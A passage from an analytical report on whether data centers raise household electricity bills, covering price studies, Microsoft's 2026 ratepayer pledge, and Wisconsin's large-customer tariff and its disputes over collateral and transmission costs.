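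*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and also found that electricity prices rise, though only some time after data centers arrive. A paper by two researchers, one at Georgia Tech, found a small average increase in a subset of US counties after their first data center opened.

A University of Southern California study of utilities from 2015 to 2025 found a much smaller effect. Each time a utility's data center capacity doubled, residential prices were 0.62 percent higher, or about a dollar a month. For-profit utilities, which serve 68 percent of customers in the sample, showed no significant effect. The increase appeared mainly among cooperatives and city-owned utilities, perhaps because they are smaller and less able to protect themselves against swings in market prices. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the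 National Center for Energy Analytics, a research group, presents these results under the subtitle "Don't Blame the Data Centers"; one of the study's two researchers co-wrote it.

Yet the same study found a clear effect on wholesale prices. In four regional markets, including PJM and Texas, prices in a zone rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after data centers arrived. Utilities buy some power in advance and average their costs over their whole territory, so a wholesale increase can take a long time to reach households and may look small when it does.

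These findings partly conflict. A 4 percent increase from one large facility is hard to reconcile with a 0.62 percent increase from a doubling of capacity, even allowing for the different measures. Scalera and colleagues also find that nonprofit utilities may soften the increase, while the California study finds the increase mostly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which are nonprofit. Until somebody explains the gap, the 13 percent figure is better read as a warning about places where data centers cluster than as a typical result.

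Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated that existing data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 percent on average nationwide. Their model covers nearly every large fuel-burning power plant in the country, including its fuel costs and outages. For each hour from 2021 to September 2025, they used it to find the cheapest plants that could meet demand with and without data centers. Nobody publishes how heavily data centers use their equipment, so the researchers tried several assumptions.

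In the area covering Virginia and the Carolinas, data centers raised wholesale prices by about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10 percent. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centers, the effect was under $1, probably because developers there had built many new power plants. In California it was under 75 cents, although Californians paid some of the highest retail prices in the country.

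The model keeps power flows between regions fixed, so it can overstate the effect in a region that imports electricity. When Kay and colleagues let power move freely across a wider area, the increase in Virginia and the Carolinas shrank substantially. The model also leaves out capacity charges and the cost of new power lines, so it can't be used to test the monitor's claim about PJM's capacity charges, and neither can the retail studies that stop in 2024.

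### Forecasts for the next few years

Most forecasts are higher than the estimates of past increases because companies plan to build far more data centers than they have built. Kay and colleagues project that wholesale prices would be about 50 percent higher in 2028 if companies built everything they have announced and ran it at full power around the clock, a scenario they consider very unlikely. In their middle scenarios, which discount the announced capacity by 40 percent and assume more realistic use, prices rise by about 20 percent. Household bills would rise by about half those percentages, because energy makes up roughly half of a retail bill.

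Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs projection that AI construction will raise electricity costs by 6 percent between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3 percent by 2028. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that prices in the state could rise by 25 percent by 2030, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reached a similar figure. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that disputes the blame placed on data centers, points out that the commission's figure is the top of a range and assumes nothing limits data center growth. It also objects that the Carnegie Mellon forecast assumes far more coal power than the commission's does.

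Zhou and colleagues modeled Texas in 2030 and found that higher wholesale prices would raise household costs by 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour if all the announced data center capacity were built, and by 0.67 cents if only a quarter were. Texas households could therefore face much of the increase even if companies cancel most of their projects. The small effect in Texas so far may also be a poor guide to the future. Zhou and colleagues cite a government projection, which assumes high demand, that data centers could raise wholesale prices there by nearly 80 percent by 2027.

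### The effect on a monthly bill

The monitor's totals allow a rough estimate of how much data centers add to a household's bill in PJM. A home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month draws about 1.4 kW on average. If it draws twice that when the grid is busiest, as Zhou and colleagues assume for Texas, it needs about 2.7 kW of capacity. That capacity cost around $2.40 a month at the price of $28.92 and will cost about $27 at the July 2026 price of $325. If data centers account for 5,000 to 20,000 MW, removing the $6.3 billion that the monitor attributes to them would lower the price to between $208 and $234. By that estimate, data centers would add $8 to $10 a month to this household's bill from June 2028. The same calculation for the three earlier auctions gives $10 to $12 a month from June 2025 until then.

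These amounts assume that the utility buys its capacity in the market and passes on the full price. A utility that owns power plants also receives the higher price for them, and its regulator may return some of that money to customers. Fixed-price contracts can delay the increase. The table also assumes full pass-through for the other wholesale estimates, so each $1 per megawatt-hour adds $1 a month to the bill for a home of this size.

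| Place and period | Costs included | Effect on a home using 1,000 kWh a month |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 to 2024 | Whole retail price (*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*) | $5 to $10 lower |
| US utilities, 2015 to 2025 | Whole retail price, per doubling of data center capacity (NCEA) | About $1 higher |
| United States, late 2025 | Wholesale energy only (Kay and colleagues) | $0.50 to $2 higher |
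| Virginia and the Carolinas, 2024 to 2025 | Wholesale energy only (Kay and colleagues) | About $5 higher |
| PJM, June 2025 to May 2029 | Capacity only (from the monitor's totals in Utility Dive) | $8 to $12 higher |
| United States, 2028 forecast | Wholesale energy only, low and middle scenarios (Kay and colleagues) | $5 to $20 higher |
| Texas, 2030 forecast | Wholesale energy and transmission, May to October (Zhou and colleagues) | $9 to $23 higher |

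Trump's premise that data centers have raised other customers' bills is well supported for PJM since June 2025. Data centers there probably add about 6 percent to a household bill of $176, the national average in August 2025 for a home of this size. PJM's modeling may also have contributed to the increase, but prices would still have been much lower without the data centers. The evidence is also reasonably strong for energy costs in Virginia and the Carolinas.

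Data centers are a weak explanation for the nationwide rise in bills before 2025. Residential prices climbed roughly 20 percent between 2021 and 2024, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), and the evidence for those years points mainly to wires, fuel, storms and general inflation. So the 30 percent rise in utility bills that Trump blamed on Biden in the same post had little to do with data centers. The case for acting in January 2026 rested more on future bills. In PJM, some of those were already certain, because auctions had already set capacity prices through May 2028.

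## Microsoft's pledge of 13 January

Microsoft began developing its plan in September 2025, four months before Trump's post. GeekWire reported that Brad Smith, the company's president, had noticed opinion shifting in Wisconsin, his home state, where Microsoft is building a large campus. In 2024 residents wanted to talk to him about jobs, but by October 2025 they mostly talked about electricity prices and water. Smith launched the plan in Washington on 13 January and explained it in a Microsoft blog post, *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026).

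Smith made five commitments to communities with Microsoft data centers. The company would cover its own costs so that its data centers do not raise local electricity prices. It would use less water and put back more than it takes, create jobs for residents, add to the local tax base, and invest in AI training and local nonprofits. Smith wrote that Microsoft aimed to "bring these commitments to life in the first half of this year."

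### Four steps on electricity

Smith wrote that some people had suggested the public should help pay for the extra electricity AI needs because AI would do so much good. He agreed about the benefits but thought that asking the public to pay would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic", especially when technology companies were so profitable. When O'Brien and Levy asked him who had made the suggestion, for *Microsoft leader pushes tech industry to 'pay our way'* (2026), he declined to name anyone. The political objection was probably more pressing than the one about fairness, since local boards had been rejecting data centers.

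Microsoft said it would ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates "high enough to cover the electricity ...", including the cost of any infrastructure they need. A month earlier, Amazon had instead argued that existing rates already covered its costs, and released a study it had commissioned from E3. Power Magazine's *Microsoft Commits to Full Electricity Cost Recovery in Data Center Communities* reports E3's finding that the Amazon data centers it examined would bring in about $33,500 per MW more in 2025 than they cost to serve. E3 looked at individual sites and left out the plants and lines that a utility may need to serve many data centers together.

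The next step was to plan with utilities early. Microsoft would tell them how much power it expected to need, contract for it in advance, and pay for any transmission line and substation improvements its expansion required. Smith said the company already made such payments. As an example of working with utilities, he wrote that Microsoft had contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation in the area of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the wholesale electricity market in much of the Midwest. That was more than double what the company was using there.

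Smith also promised more efficient data centers. Power Magazine cites software that has let Microsoft use about 800 MW of spare power inside its existing data centers since 2019. Each megawatt found this way is one less for utilities to supply, at least until Microsoft fills the space with more servers. The last step was lobbying for faster permits and grid connections, a larger grid, and new rates for large users.

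### What the promise covers

Smith told residents that Microsoft's data centers would not increase "your electricity prices", which matches Trump's promise. His detailed commitments are narrower. They apply to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, a phrase he used several times. Microsoft also rents space in other companies' data centers (colocation). The owner of such a site often deals with the utility, so Microsoft could keep these commitments while a building full of its servers shifted costs to households. Stand.earth's petition *Tell Microsoft to act like a climate leader* asks the company to hold colocation sites to the standards the environmental group wants for Microsoft's own. The petition is about renewable energy, transparency and community benefits, but the same gap exists for electricity rates.

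Smith's stated goal was that the cost of serving the data centers "is not passed on to residential customers." A commission could meet that goal by moving the cost onto small businesses and factories. Smith probably did not intend that, and Microsoft's later proposal in Nevada was meant to protect small businesses as well.

The promise about rates also depends on state commissions, as Smith acknowledged to O'Brien and Levy: "At the end of the day, it requires the approval of the utilities commissions." A new rate for large users would also apply to Microsoft's competitors, who may oppose it. Microsoft controls what its lawyers ask commissions to do, so those requests are a fair way to judge whether it is keeping its word.

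The pledge clearly covers one of the four costs that a data center can cause, the electricity itself. It also largely covers new plants and lines, since Smith included the cost of "adding" infrastructure as well as using it. Microsoft has since worded the pledge slightly differently on a web page about its energy use, promising rates that cover its electricity and "our share of infrastructure costs". In the first section's invented example, that share could mean either the $200 million a year that the data center added to costs or the $125 million it paid at the average price.

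The biggest gap in the pledge is higher market prices. Smith's broad promise would include them, but none of the four steps commits Microsoft to paying for the effect of its demand on other people's bills. Its contracts for new generation would help, but how much depends on the type of plants and when they open, which Smith did not specify for the 7.9 GW. If all of it were wind farms running at 40 percent of their maximum output, they would produce about 3.2 GW on average, which might be less than Microsoft already uses in the region. New plants also start supplying power years after the contracts are signed. Of the 40 GW of renewable supply that Microsoft has contracted for since 2020, 19 GW is running.

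The 7.9 GW is also in the Midwest, while the best evidence that data centers have raised household bills comes from PJM. Smith gave no figure for PJM, but Microsoft expects the Crane Clean Energy Center, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, to start supplying its data centers in 2027.

Smith did not say who would pay if Microsoft used less power than it had forecast, so the pledge leaves stranded costs largely to later contracts. Sharing forecasts early and signing contracts in advance makes a wrong forecast less likely, but he offered no minimum payment, exit fee or contract length in case a forecast is wrong.

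### The arrangement in Wyoming

Smith's main example of success was Cheyenne, Wyoming, where Microsoft and the local utility, Black Hills Energy, designed a special rate that the state commission approved in 2016. Microsoft expected its data center there to outgrow the utility's capacity. The utility's summer demand peaked at only 212 MW, so one fast-growing customer could force it to build a new power plant.

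Normally the utility would have built that plant and added it to the rate base, for all its customers to pay off. Microsoft would separately have bought backup generators for its servers, which would have sat idle almost all the time. The two companies decided that one set of gas turbines could do both jobs. As Utility Dive explained at the time, Microsoft pays for the turbines, and the utility can tell the data center to switch to them when demand on the grid peaks. Otherwise, the utility buys power for Microsoft on the wholesale market and charges the company the actual cost.

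This protects other customers from both the cost of new plants and stranded costs. Chris Kilpatrick, then the utility's director of rates, pointed out that Microsoft might stay in Cheyenne for only 10 or 15 years, while utilities build plants to last 40. If Microsoft leaves, the company is left with the turbines. Wyoming's Office of Consumer Advocate, which represents ratepayers, endorsed the arrangement.

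The current version of the rate, Black Hills Energy's *Large Power Contract Service* (2024), is much more specific than Smith's pledge. A customer must have generating capacity equal to at least 115 percent of its own peak demand. If the customer falls short, the utility can buy the missing capacity on its behalf or cut its service. When the utility buys power for data centers and ordinary customers at the same time, the ordinary customers get the cheapest power. The utility also calculates each large customer's costs separately instead of pooling them with everyone else's.

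Black Hills earns no return on a plant that the customer supplies, so under the rate, the customer pays a management fee to make up for the lost earnings. In the rate document's example, 37 MW of capacity costs $56.7 million, and the fee starts at $8.16 per kW a month and averages $6.01 over 15 years. Black Hills and the customer negotiate the actual fee.

The results look good, although most of the evidence comes from the utility. *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* (Jean, 2026) reports that Black Hills serves about a dozen data center sites and has asked for only one base rate increase in the last decade. Base rates leave out fuel and purchased power, which customers pay for through separate adjustments. A Black Hills vice president told Jean that rates had "held steady" because of the data centers, but had no figure for the savings. No large customer has yet left or cut back,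 so nobody knows how well the protection works when one does.

Cheyenne may also have been an unusually easy case. Microsoft was adding tens of megawatts there in 2016, while some of its new campuses need a gigawatt or more. Wyoming has no capacity auction like PJM's. Microsoft probably also saved money by covering its own costs, since Brian Janous, who ran its energy strategy, told Utility Dive that avoiding a rate increase would eventually save more than the turbines cost. Another Microsoft manager said that five regulated utilities served the company's data centers and only one had agreed to such a rate.

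### Property taxes and sales taxes

Smith also promised that Microsoft would not ask municipalities to lower its property taxes when it buys land or proposes a data center. Such discounts affect the same residents who pay the electricity bills, because a town that gives one has less money for schools and roads or has to raise other people's taxes.

Smith's promise was a real change in Georgia, where Microsoft had received a $14.5 million tax break for a data center in Palmetto in 2020 and a $75 million one for a project in Union City in 2024, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). The promise covered only future requests, so the company could have kept both. But by August, AJC reported, Microsoft had gone further than Smith promised and was trying to give up existing property tax breaks near Atlanta.

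The promise does not cover state sales tax exemptions, which let companies buy servers and other equipment tax-free. These can be worth a great deal because a data center replaces its equipment every few years. At a tax rate of 5 percent, the exemption saves a company $50 million on every $1 billion it spends on equipment. Smith told AJC that such exemptions were a "smart economic growth strategy", and Microsoft was not asking Georgia to change its program.

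Audits in Georgia have repeatedly found that the exemptions cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars, and a University of Georgia study estimated that 70 percent of the data center projects would probably have come without them, AJC reported. Wisconsin's exemption has no end date. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, told Wisconsin Public Radio that Microsoft "can access this tax exemption forever". The industry defends the exemptions by saying that states compete for data centers. A representative of the developer Cloverleaf said in the same report that he thought every state with substantial data center investment had an exemption. This competition explains why no state wants to be the first to drop its exemption, but the Georgia estimate implies that most of the money went to companies that would have come anyway.

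### Doubts about detail and enforcement

Several observers thought the pledge was too vague to assess. On the day Smith announced it, Bloomberg noted in *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) that it was unclear how Microsoft would achieve its goals. In February the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, wrote in *Microsoft’s Community-First Plan needs more work* (2026) that the plan's success would depend on whether the company's actions matched its commitments.

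Consumer advocates complained, O'Brien and Levy reported, that large data center companies often negotiate confidential deals with utilities, so outsiders may never find out whether the price covers the cost. Microsoft's own model in Wyoming has this problem. Black Hills must file each large customer's contract with the state commission, but the filing is confidential, which lets the commission but not the public check the price.

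Smith told O'Brien and Levy that residents were asking "completely reasonable questions" and that he thought Microsoft could satisfy them by working with utilities and paying its own way. The tariffs he wanted would be enforceable, unlike a pledge in a blog post. But if a commission sets a rate too low, nobody can make Microsoft pay more.

The pledge may still have had some influence as a public standard. Latitude Media reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected it to push the other large companies to follow. It also gave opponents something to quote whenever Microsoft argued for paying less in a rate case.

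### What Microsoft did by December 2026

By the end of June, Microsoft had turned parts of its January pledge into concrete proposals and contracts. It signed the White House pledge in March, and in April it published *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026), the first of the plans for other countries that Smith had promised. In May it took a more important step, asking Nevada's utility commission to adopt what it called a Ratepayer Protection Tariff.

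*Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs* (Wilden, 2026) describes how the tariff would split the cost of a project's infrastructure into two parts. The data center would pay one part. The other would cover whatever benefits the wider system, and the commission could let the utility add it to the rate base. If a new line cost $100 million and the commission decided that 30 percent of it benefited everyone, the data center would pay $70 million, and all customers, including the data center, would pay off the other $30 million. The tariff would protect households well if the commission kept the shared part small, but much less if large companies could persuade it that most new lines benefit everyone.

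The proposal also includes a public ledger of these costs, from planning to operation, which would partly answer the complaint about secret deals. Travis Kavulla, head of policy at the energy company Base Power, called the plan "really good actually", according to Energy Central's *Has Microsoft cracked the ratepayer protection code?*. He thought it would reduce cost shifting and still let data centers get power quickly.

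In June Microsoft announced a 2 GW campus in Pecos, Texas, with a gas-fired power plant on the site. In *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026), the company wrote that it was paying for the new generation and the supporting infrastructure. It will buy the power from a Chevron subsidiary under a 20-year agreement, according to Orrick's *Microsoft Expands Global Data Center Capacity with 2 GW Data Center* (2026). The Decoder reported that the plant will supply the campus off the public grid. If so, Pecos will come close to what Trump described in January, though the plant's demand for gas could still affect its price. Construction will take five to seven years.

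In October Microsoft secured 1,100 MW for a campus in Indiana from the utility company NiSource, two years before the supply begins, which fits Smith's promise to contract in advance. The contract runs through 2048, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Secures 1,100 MW Power Deal With NiSource* (Prior, 2026). That is about 20 years of service, while the median minimum term in recent large-load tariffs is 12 years. How well the contract protects other customers depends on the price and on what Microsoft owes if it uses less power than it contracted for.

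Microsoft's record is more mixed when others proposed the terms. In Wisconsin, where the state commission had approved a version of the rate that Microsoft supported, the utility We Energies and the American Transmission Company asked federal regulators to approve a minimum transmission charge for Microsoft's Mount Pleasant campus. They argued that the charge would protect other customers if the campus used less power than expected. Microsoft and ratepayer advocates both objected that the plan did too little to keep Wisconsin residents from paying for the construction (Kiefer, 2026, *Microsoft challenges ATC plan for data center transmission costs*).

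The advocates' support makes Microsoft's objection more credible, although Microsoft also has an obvious interest in avoiding a charge on itself. Vaughan, in *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities’ Side Against Utilities*, describes a wider pattern of data center developers becoming better at standing up for consumers when utilities propose to make the public pay.

Microsoft's argument in Virginia is harder to reconcile with the pledge. In July the State Corporation Commission considered making large customers pay directly for transmission built for them. E&E News' *Virginia mulls shifting major grid costs to data centers* reported that Microsoft's lawyer, Cliona Mary Robb, argued that the evidence did not adequately answer "basic questions" about the proposal, and that the commission was trying to do in three months what had taken Pennsylvania more than a year. E&E News' *Virginia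 to offload more grid costs onto data centers* reported that the commission still ordered the utility Dominion Energy to change its policy so that it could charge data centers up front for the substations and lines that connect them to the main grid.

By September, Microsoft was keeping open the option of challenging the order and had until November to file a formal appeal (DiGangi, 2026, *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*). Robb's objections were about evidence and timing, so they do not strictly contradict the pledge. A company can also pay for a substation through its rates over many years instead of up front, but an up-front payment is safer for other customers because nothing is left to pay if the data center closes. Smith had written in January that Microsoft already paid for substation improvements its data centers required, so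 the company might have been expected to welcome a rule requiring everyone to do so.

Microsoft has not publicly backed away from the promise. In November Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centers, told a conference in Houston that the company did not want other consumers to pay for its growth, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). Microsoft will probably have another chance to act on that in Virginia, where the State Corporation Commission left open whether data centers should also pay for transmission beyond their direct connections, which costs billions of dollars more, according to the conservation group PEC in *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission*.

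## The Wisconsin rate for very large customers

In their January pledges, Microsoft and OpenAI both cited a proposed Wisconsin rate for data centers as proof that they would pay for their electricity. We Energies, the state's largest for-profit electric utility, had proposed the rate, and the state commission had not yet ruled on it. The proposal would have let a data center pay for only three quarters of a new power plant and leave the rest to other customers. The commission removed that option in April 2026, so the approved rate is stricter than the one the companies cited.

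### Two campuses

We Energies applied for the tariff in March 2025 because two very large customers were moving into its territory. One was Microsoft, which had announced a $3.3 billion data center in Mount Pleasant a year earlier. The site had been meant for the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, whose project fell well short of expectations, according to WisBusiness' *MON AM News* (2026).

The other campus is in Port Washington. The developer Vantage is building it for OpenAI and the cloud computing company Oracle, which will be the main tenant. The first phase needs 1.3 GW, roughly ten times the demand of the steel mill that was Wisconsin's largest electricity user until recently, according to Kiefer's *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules* (2026). We Energies has a tentative deadline of late 2027 to supply it.

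The commission expected such customers to add the equivalent of at least half the utility's existing system within five years. According to a June filing by Clean Wisconsin (2026), an environmental group that took part in the case, the commission wrote that no historical data showed how customers of this size affect other customers' rates. The national studies of past bills are little help here because they mostly cover places where data centers were a much smaller part of the system.

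We Energies proposed to stop pooling the cost of power plants for these customers. Each data center would "subscribe" to particular plants, either existing ones or new ones built for it. The proposed contracts would last at least ten years, and the tariff would apply only to customers with at least 500 MW of demand. From the start, We Energies also supported making a data center that left its contract early pay the full cost of the plants built for it.

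### Who would pay for a $1 billion plant

WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs* describes two ways to pay for a new plant under the proposal. With the "full-benefits" option, the data center would pay the whole construction cost and keep the revenue from selling surplus power, along with any renewable energy credits (tradable certificates for power from sources such as wind and solar).

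Under the "capacity-only" option, the data center would pay 75 percent of a plant's construction cost. Other customers would pay the other 25 percent and all of the fuel costs, and in return they would receive the revenue from power sales. For a $1 billion plant, the data center would pay $750 million and other customers $250 million, before the utility's return.

Whether that was a good deal for households depended on the power market. Suppose paying off the plant costs $100 million a year, including the utility's return, and fuel costs another $60 million. Under the capacity-only option, other customers pay $25 million for the plant and $60 million for fuel, a total of $85 million. The table compares a year when power sales bring in $110 million with one when they bring in $70 million.

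| Option and payer | Sales of $110 million | Sales of $70 million |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-only: data center | Pays $75 million | Pays $75 million |
| Capacity-only: other customers | Gain $25 million | Lose $15 million |
| Full-benefits: data center | Pays $50 million | Pays $90 million |
| Full-benefits: other customers | No effect | No effect |

The capacity-only option gives the data center a fixed price for its share of the plant and leaves other customers with the gains or losses from selling power on the market. Households come out ahead only if revenue from those sales exceeds fuel costs by more than $25 million. That could easily happen in a region short of power, and MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, expects it may have to add generation at twice the current rate to avoid shortfalls.

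The capacity-only option did put other customers at risk, though, because they would still owe $25 million a year if the plant sat idle. A data center that could choose between the options would also have reason to pick capacity-only for the plants it expected to earn the least, leaving other customers with the worst investments.

### The utility's case and the objections

We Energies argued that the proposal was much better for other customers than having no special rate, in which case data centers would pay as ordinary large industrial customers. Richard Stasik, a We Energies vice president, testified in January that the proposal would save other customers $1.5 billion by comparison, according to VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators*.

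Charging data centers ordinary rates could be expensive for everyone else. If data centers make the electric system 50% larger, they will account for a third of it. At average prices, they might pay only about a third of the cost of a new $1 billion plant built for them, though they would also help pay for older plants.

The $1.5 billion figure is evidence for having a special rate, but not for the capacity-only option. Critics wanted the commission to compare that option with one in which data centers paid for everything. Cassie Steiner of the Sierra Club of Wisconsin, an environmental group, argued that the safest course was to make large customers "own both the costs and the benefits", even though other customers would lose the chance of revenue from power sales. She also objected to the 500 MW threshold, because smaller data centers would pose the same kind of risk but stay on ordinary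 rates.

The NAACP (2026) and allied groups opposed the proposal for broader reasons. In February they asked the commission to require public disclosure of each project's costs and environmental effects, and independent assessments at least every five years. They also wanted data centers to pay into a statewide fund for communities with high energy costs and pollution. The commission later ordered more reporting, but its summary of the decision does not mention such a fund.

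The groups warned that approving the tariff would raise bills because data centers would increase demand. This objection applies more to data centers than to the tariff, since the commission does not decide whether companies may build them. Its chair, Summer Strand, said data centers "can and will" operate in Wisconsin with or without a special rate. Rejecting the proposal outright would have put Microsoft and Vantage on the industrial rate, which Strand thought would harm existing customers.

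### What the commission decided

In a unanimous ruling on 24 April 2026, the three commissioners removed the capacity-only option, so data centers must pay all the costs of the plants built for them, including fuel. In the example, other customers would owe nothing toward the $1 billion plant and receive nothing from its sales. Commissioner Marcus Hawkins said the capacity-only option would have put costs on other customers early on and left them paying for a quarter of "something they may not need".

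The commission also raised the minimum contract from 10 years to 15, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026). That is three years longer than the median for recent large-load tariffs, but much shorter than the life of most power plants. The commissioners seem to have considered this gap, because the utility will earn a lower return on a plant built for a data center if the plant later stops serving data centers. Other customers may still end up paying for that plant, so data centers pay "100 percent" while they are there, but perhaps not over the plant's whole life.

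Clean Wisconsin's *State regulators make substantial modifications to We Energies' AI data center tariff* (2026) reports that the new tariff is mandatory above 100 MW. The original threshold was 500 MW. In July, Scott Lauber, the chief executive of We Energies' parent company, told investors that potential new customers were looking for 400 to 500 MW each, according to WisBusiness' *WEC Energy Group CEO confident Oracle will meet collateral requirements* (2026). Under the original threshold, most or all of them could have stayed on ordinary industrial rates.

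We Energies must now report on how the tariff works in practice and give more information about its agreements with data centers. The commission also created a way to change the terms later. The reporting partly addresses a complaint about Microsoft's arrangement in Wyoming, where the contracts are confidential. Its usefulness will depend on how much of it the public gets to see.

A data center must also subscribe to enough capacity to cover its own peak demand, which limits its effect on market prices if the plants are new. If it subscribes to an existing plant, it adds demand to the region without adding supply. The commission also kept a provision that lets data centers use somewhat more than they have subscribed to before they pay a premium. Both the reliance on existing plants and this provision could expose other customers to higher market prices, though probably much less than if data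 centers brought no capacity.

Microsoft welcomed the ruling even though it had lost the 75 percent option. Its senior director of energy markets, Jeff Riles, said the tariff gave the company "a clear path" to keep investing while protecting other ratepayers. This reaction is some evidence that Microsoft meant what it said in January about power plants. We Energies also praised the decision.

### Oracle's $7 billion in collateral

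The commission issued its written order on 21 May. The requirement that caused the most trouble was that data center companies with credit ratings below A- must provide cash or a letter of credit (a bank guarantee) before they receive service. This collateral must cover the value of the new plants built for them. We Energies had wanted a less strict requirement and the freedom to waive it, but the commission removed that freedom. Under state law, the commission can approve this kind of rate only if it finds that the rate will not harm the utility's shareholders or its other customers.

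Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build AI data centers, was rated BBB. It estimated that it would need a letter of credit for more than $7 billion, which could cost more than $100 million a year, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *We Energies, Oracle Want Looser Financial Protections for Data Centers* (2026).

If the plants for Port Washington are worth about $7 billion, as Oracle estimates, and all of them had come under the capacity-only option, the disputed 75/25 split would have left other customers responsible for about $1.75 billion of construction costs.

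In June, We Energies, Vantage and the developer Cloverleaf asked the commission to loosen the rule. They proposed that Oracle provide a letter of credit for only 10 percent of the required security, or about $700 million. We Energies argued that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before the utility or its customers suffered losses, and that the plants could serve other customers even if Oracle went bankrupt. It also warned that the rule could drive investment out of Wisconsin.

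The argument about the plants is partly right, because a power plant in a region short of supply is worth something to another buyer. But a utility that has just built more than a gigawatt of capacity for one customer may not find another buyer quickly, and existing customers might have to pay in the meantime. Later events weakened the claim about Oracle's value. Clean Wisconsin pointed out that Oracle's shares had fallen by as much as 12 percent in one day that June, a loss of $72 billion.

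Oracle sued the commission on 19 June, arguing that the A- threshold was not "needed to prevent harm" to other customers, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Oracle sues Wisconsin regulators* (2026). On 9 July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. That was below the benchmark We Energies had originally proposed, so Oracle would have had to provide collateral even under the utility's plan. Oracle's rating had changed within weeks, and its contract will run for at least 15 years, which is a good argument for the commission's caution.

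The commission declined to reopen the matter in July, and Oracle dropped its lawsuit on 17 August. Lauber had told investors in July that he was confident Oracle would provide the collateral, although a company spokesperson could not say when. Other utilities may not follow the same standard. Northern States Power, which serves parts of northwestern Wisconsin, has proposed a credit-rating threshold of BBB- for its large customers. A company with Oracle's July rating would meet that threshold and would not have to post collateral.

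### The cost of transmission

At the April meeting, Commissioner Kristy Nieto said that "existing Wisconsin customers should not pay a single cent" to subsidize data centers, but Hawkins estimated that We Energies' existing customers would pay about $63 million by 2027, and close to $100 million by 2028, for transmission that data centers need.

The American Transmission Company (ATC), in which Wisconsin's largest utilities own a majority stake, builds most of these lines. It charges the utilities, which pass the cost on to customers according to their electricity use. A line built for a data center can go into service while the data center is using little or no power, so existing customers pay most of the cost at first. They could keep paying if the data center never uses as much power as forecast, which Hawkins said could leave "a huge stranded asset".

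The commission set a minimum charge for transmission within We Energies' own rate. A data center will pay according to its projected or actual use, whichever is higher. The commission could not make the data centers pay the whole bill, because FERC regulates how ATC recovers its costs and ATC was not directly involved in the case.

The minimum charge helps if a forecast is too high, but We Energies still can't bill a data center for transmission until it starts drawing power. The commissioners rejected a stronger proposal to charge data centers from the start as if they were running at full power, because they worried about intruding on federal authority. Nieto called the minimum charge a "temporary stopgap measure". Hawkins noted that it doesn't help customers of other utilities, who also pay for ATC's lines.

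The amounts could grow well beyond $100 million. ATC has requested or received approval to build $2.63 billion to $2.98 billion of lines and substations for Wisconsin data centers, according to WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC's plans*. If paying off this equipment takes about 10 percent of its cost each year, as in the power plant example, the annual bill would be roughly $260 million to $300 million. Data centers would pay part of that through their rates, and their share would grow as they used more power.

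In late July, ATC and We Energies proposed an agreement to FERC and the state that would close more of the gap at Mount Pleasant. According to Schulz (2026), *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs*, ATC would charge We Energies for all the capacity it requested for Microsoft as soon as the lines went into service, even if Microsoft was not yet using them. We Energies could then pass the charge on to Microsoft. The agreement would last until 15 years after the last facility opened, and similar agreements would follow for Port Washington and for Meta's data center in Beaver Dam.

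The proposed charge is close to the one the commission had thought too risky to impose by itself, except that FERC would be approving it. Tom Content, director of the Citizens Utility Board, a ratepayer group, said the group was still checking whether it did "everything that it purports to do." By the end of August, Microsoft and ratepayer advocates had asked FERC to halt the plan.

Microsoft had also asked the state commission in June to clarify the tariff. It argued that possible changes to federal rules left unclear how We Energies would bill it for transmission, and that the commission should reconsider the matter once FERC had looked at new options. The commission did not put the request on its agenda before the July deadline, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026). Microsoft had a fair point about the uncertainty, but waiting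 for FERC would probably have left other customers less protected in the meantime.

It is still undecided which lines will be built at Port Washington. ATC applied to build substations and high-voltage lines across six counties, at an estimated cost of $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. After the commission declared the application complete, ATC filed or refiled 564 documents. In August the commission made it start again, apparently for the first time in the agency's history, as Schulz reported in *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan* (2026). ATC submitted a revised application in September. ATC had hoped to finish by the end of 2027, about when the campus needs its power, so the restart could delay either the full supply or the opening.

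### Microsoft's contract

In July, Microsoft signed a 15-year electric service contract with We Energies for Mount Pleasant. The contract requires plants built or bought to serve data centers to be in eastern Wisconsin or Michigan's Upper Peninsula, a restriction the commission had removed from the tariff, according to Kiefer in *Mount Pleasant data center contract retains power plant provision*. Clean Wisconsin had objected that the utility's original plan would limit the use of cheaper clean energy.

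If the restriction makes power more expensive, Microsoft should bear most of the extra cost, since it now pays for its plants in full. But the contract shows that a utility and its customer can agree on terms the commission declined to require, so the commission has to check individual contracts as well as the tariff.

### The rate increase for everyone else

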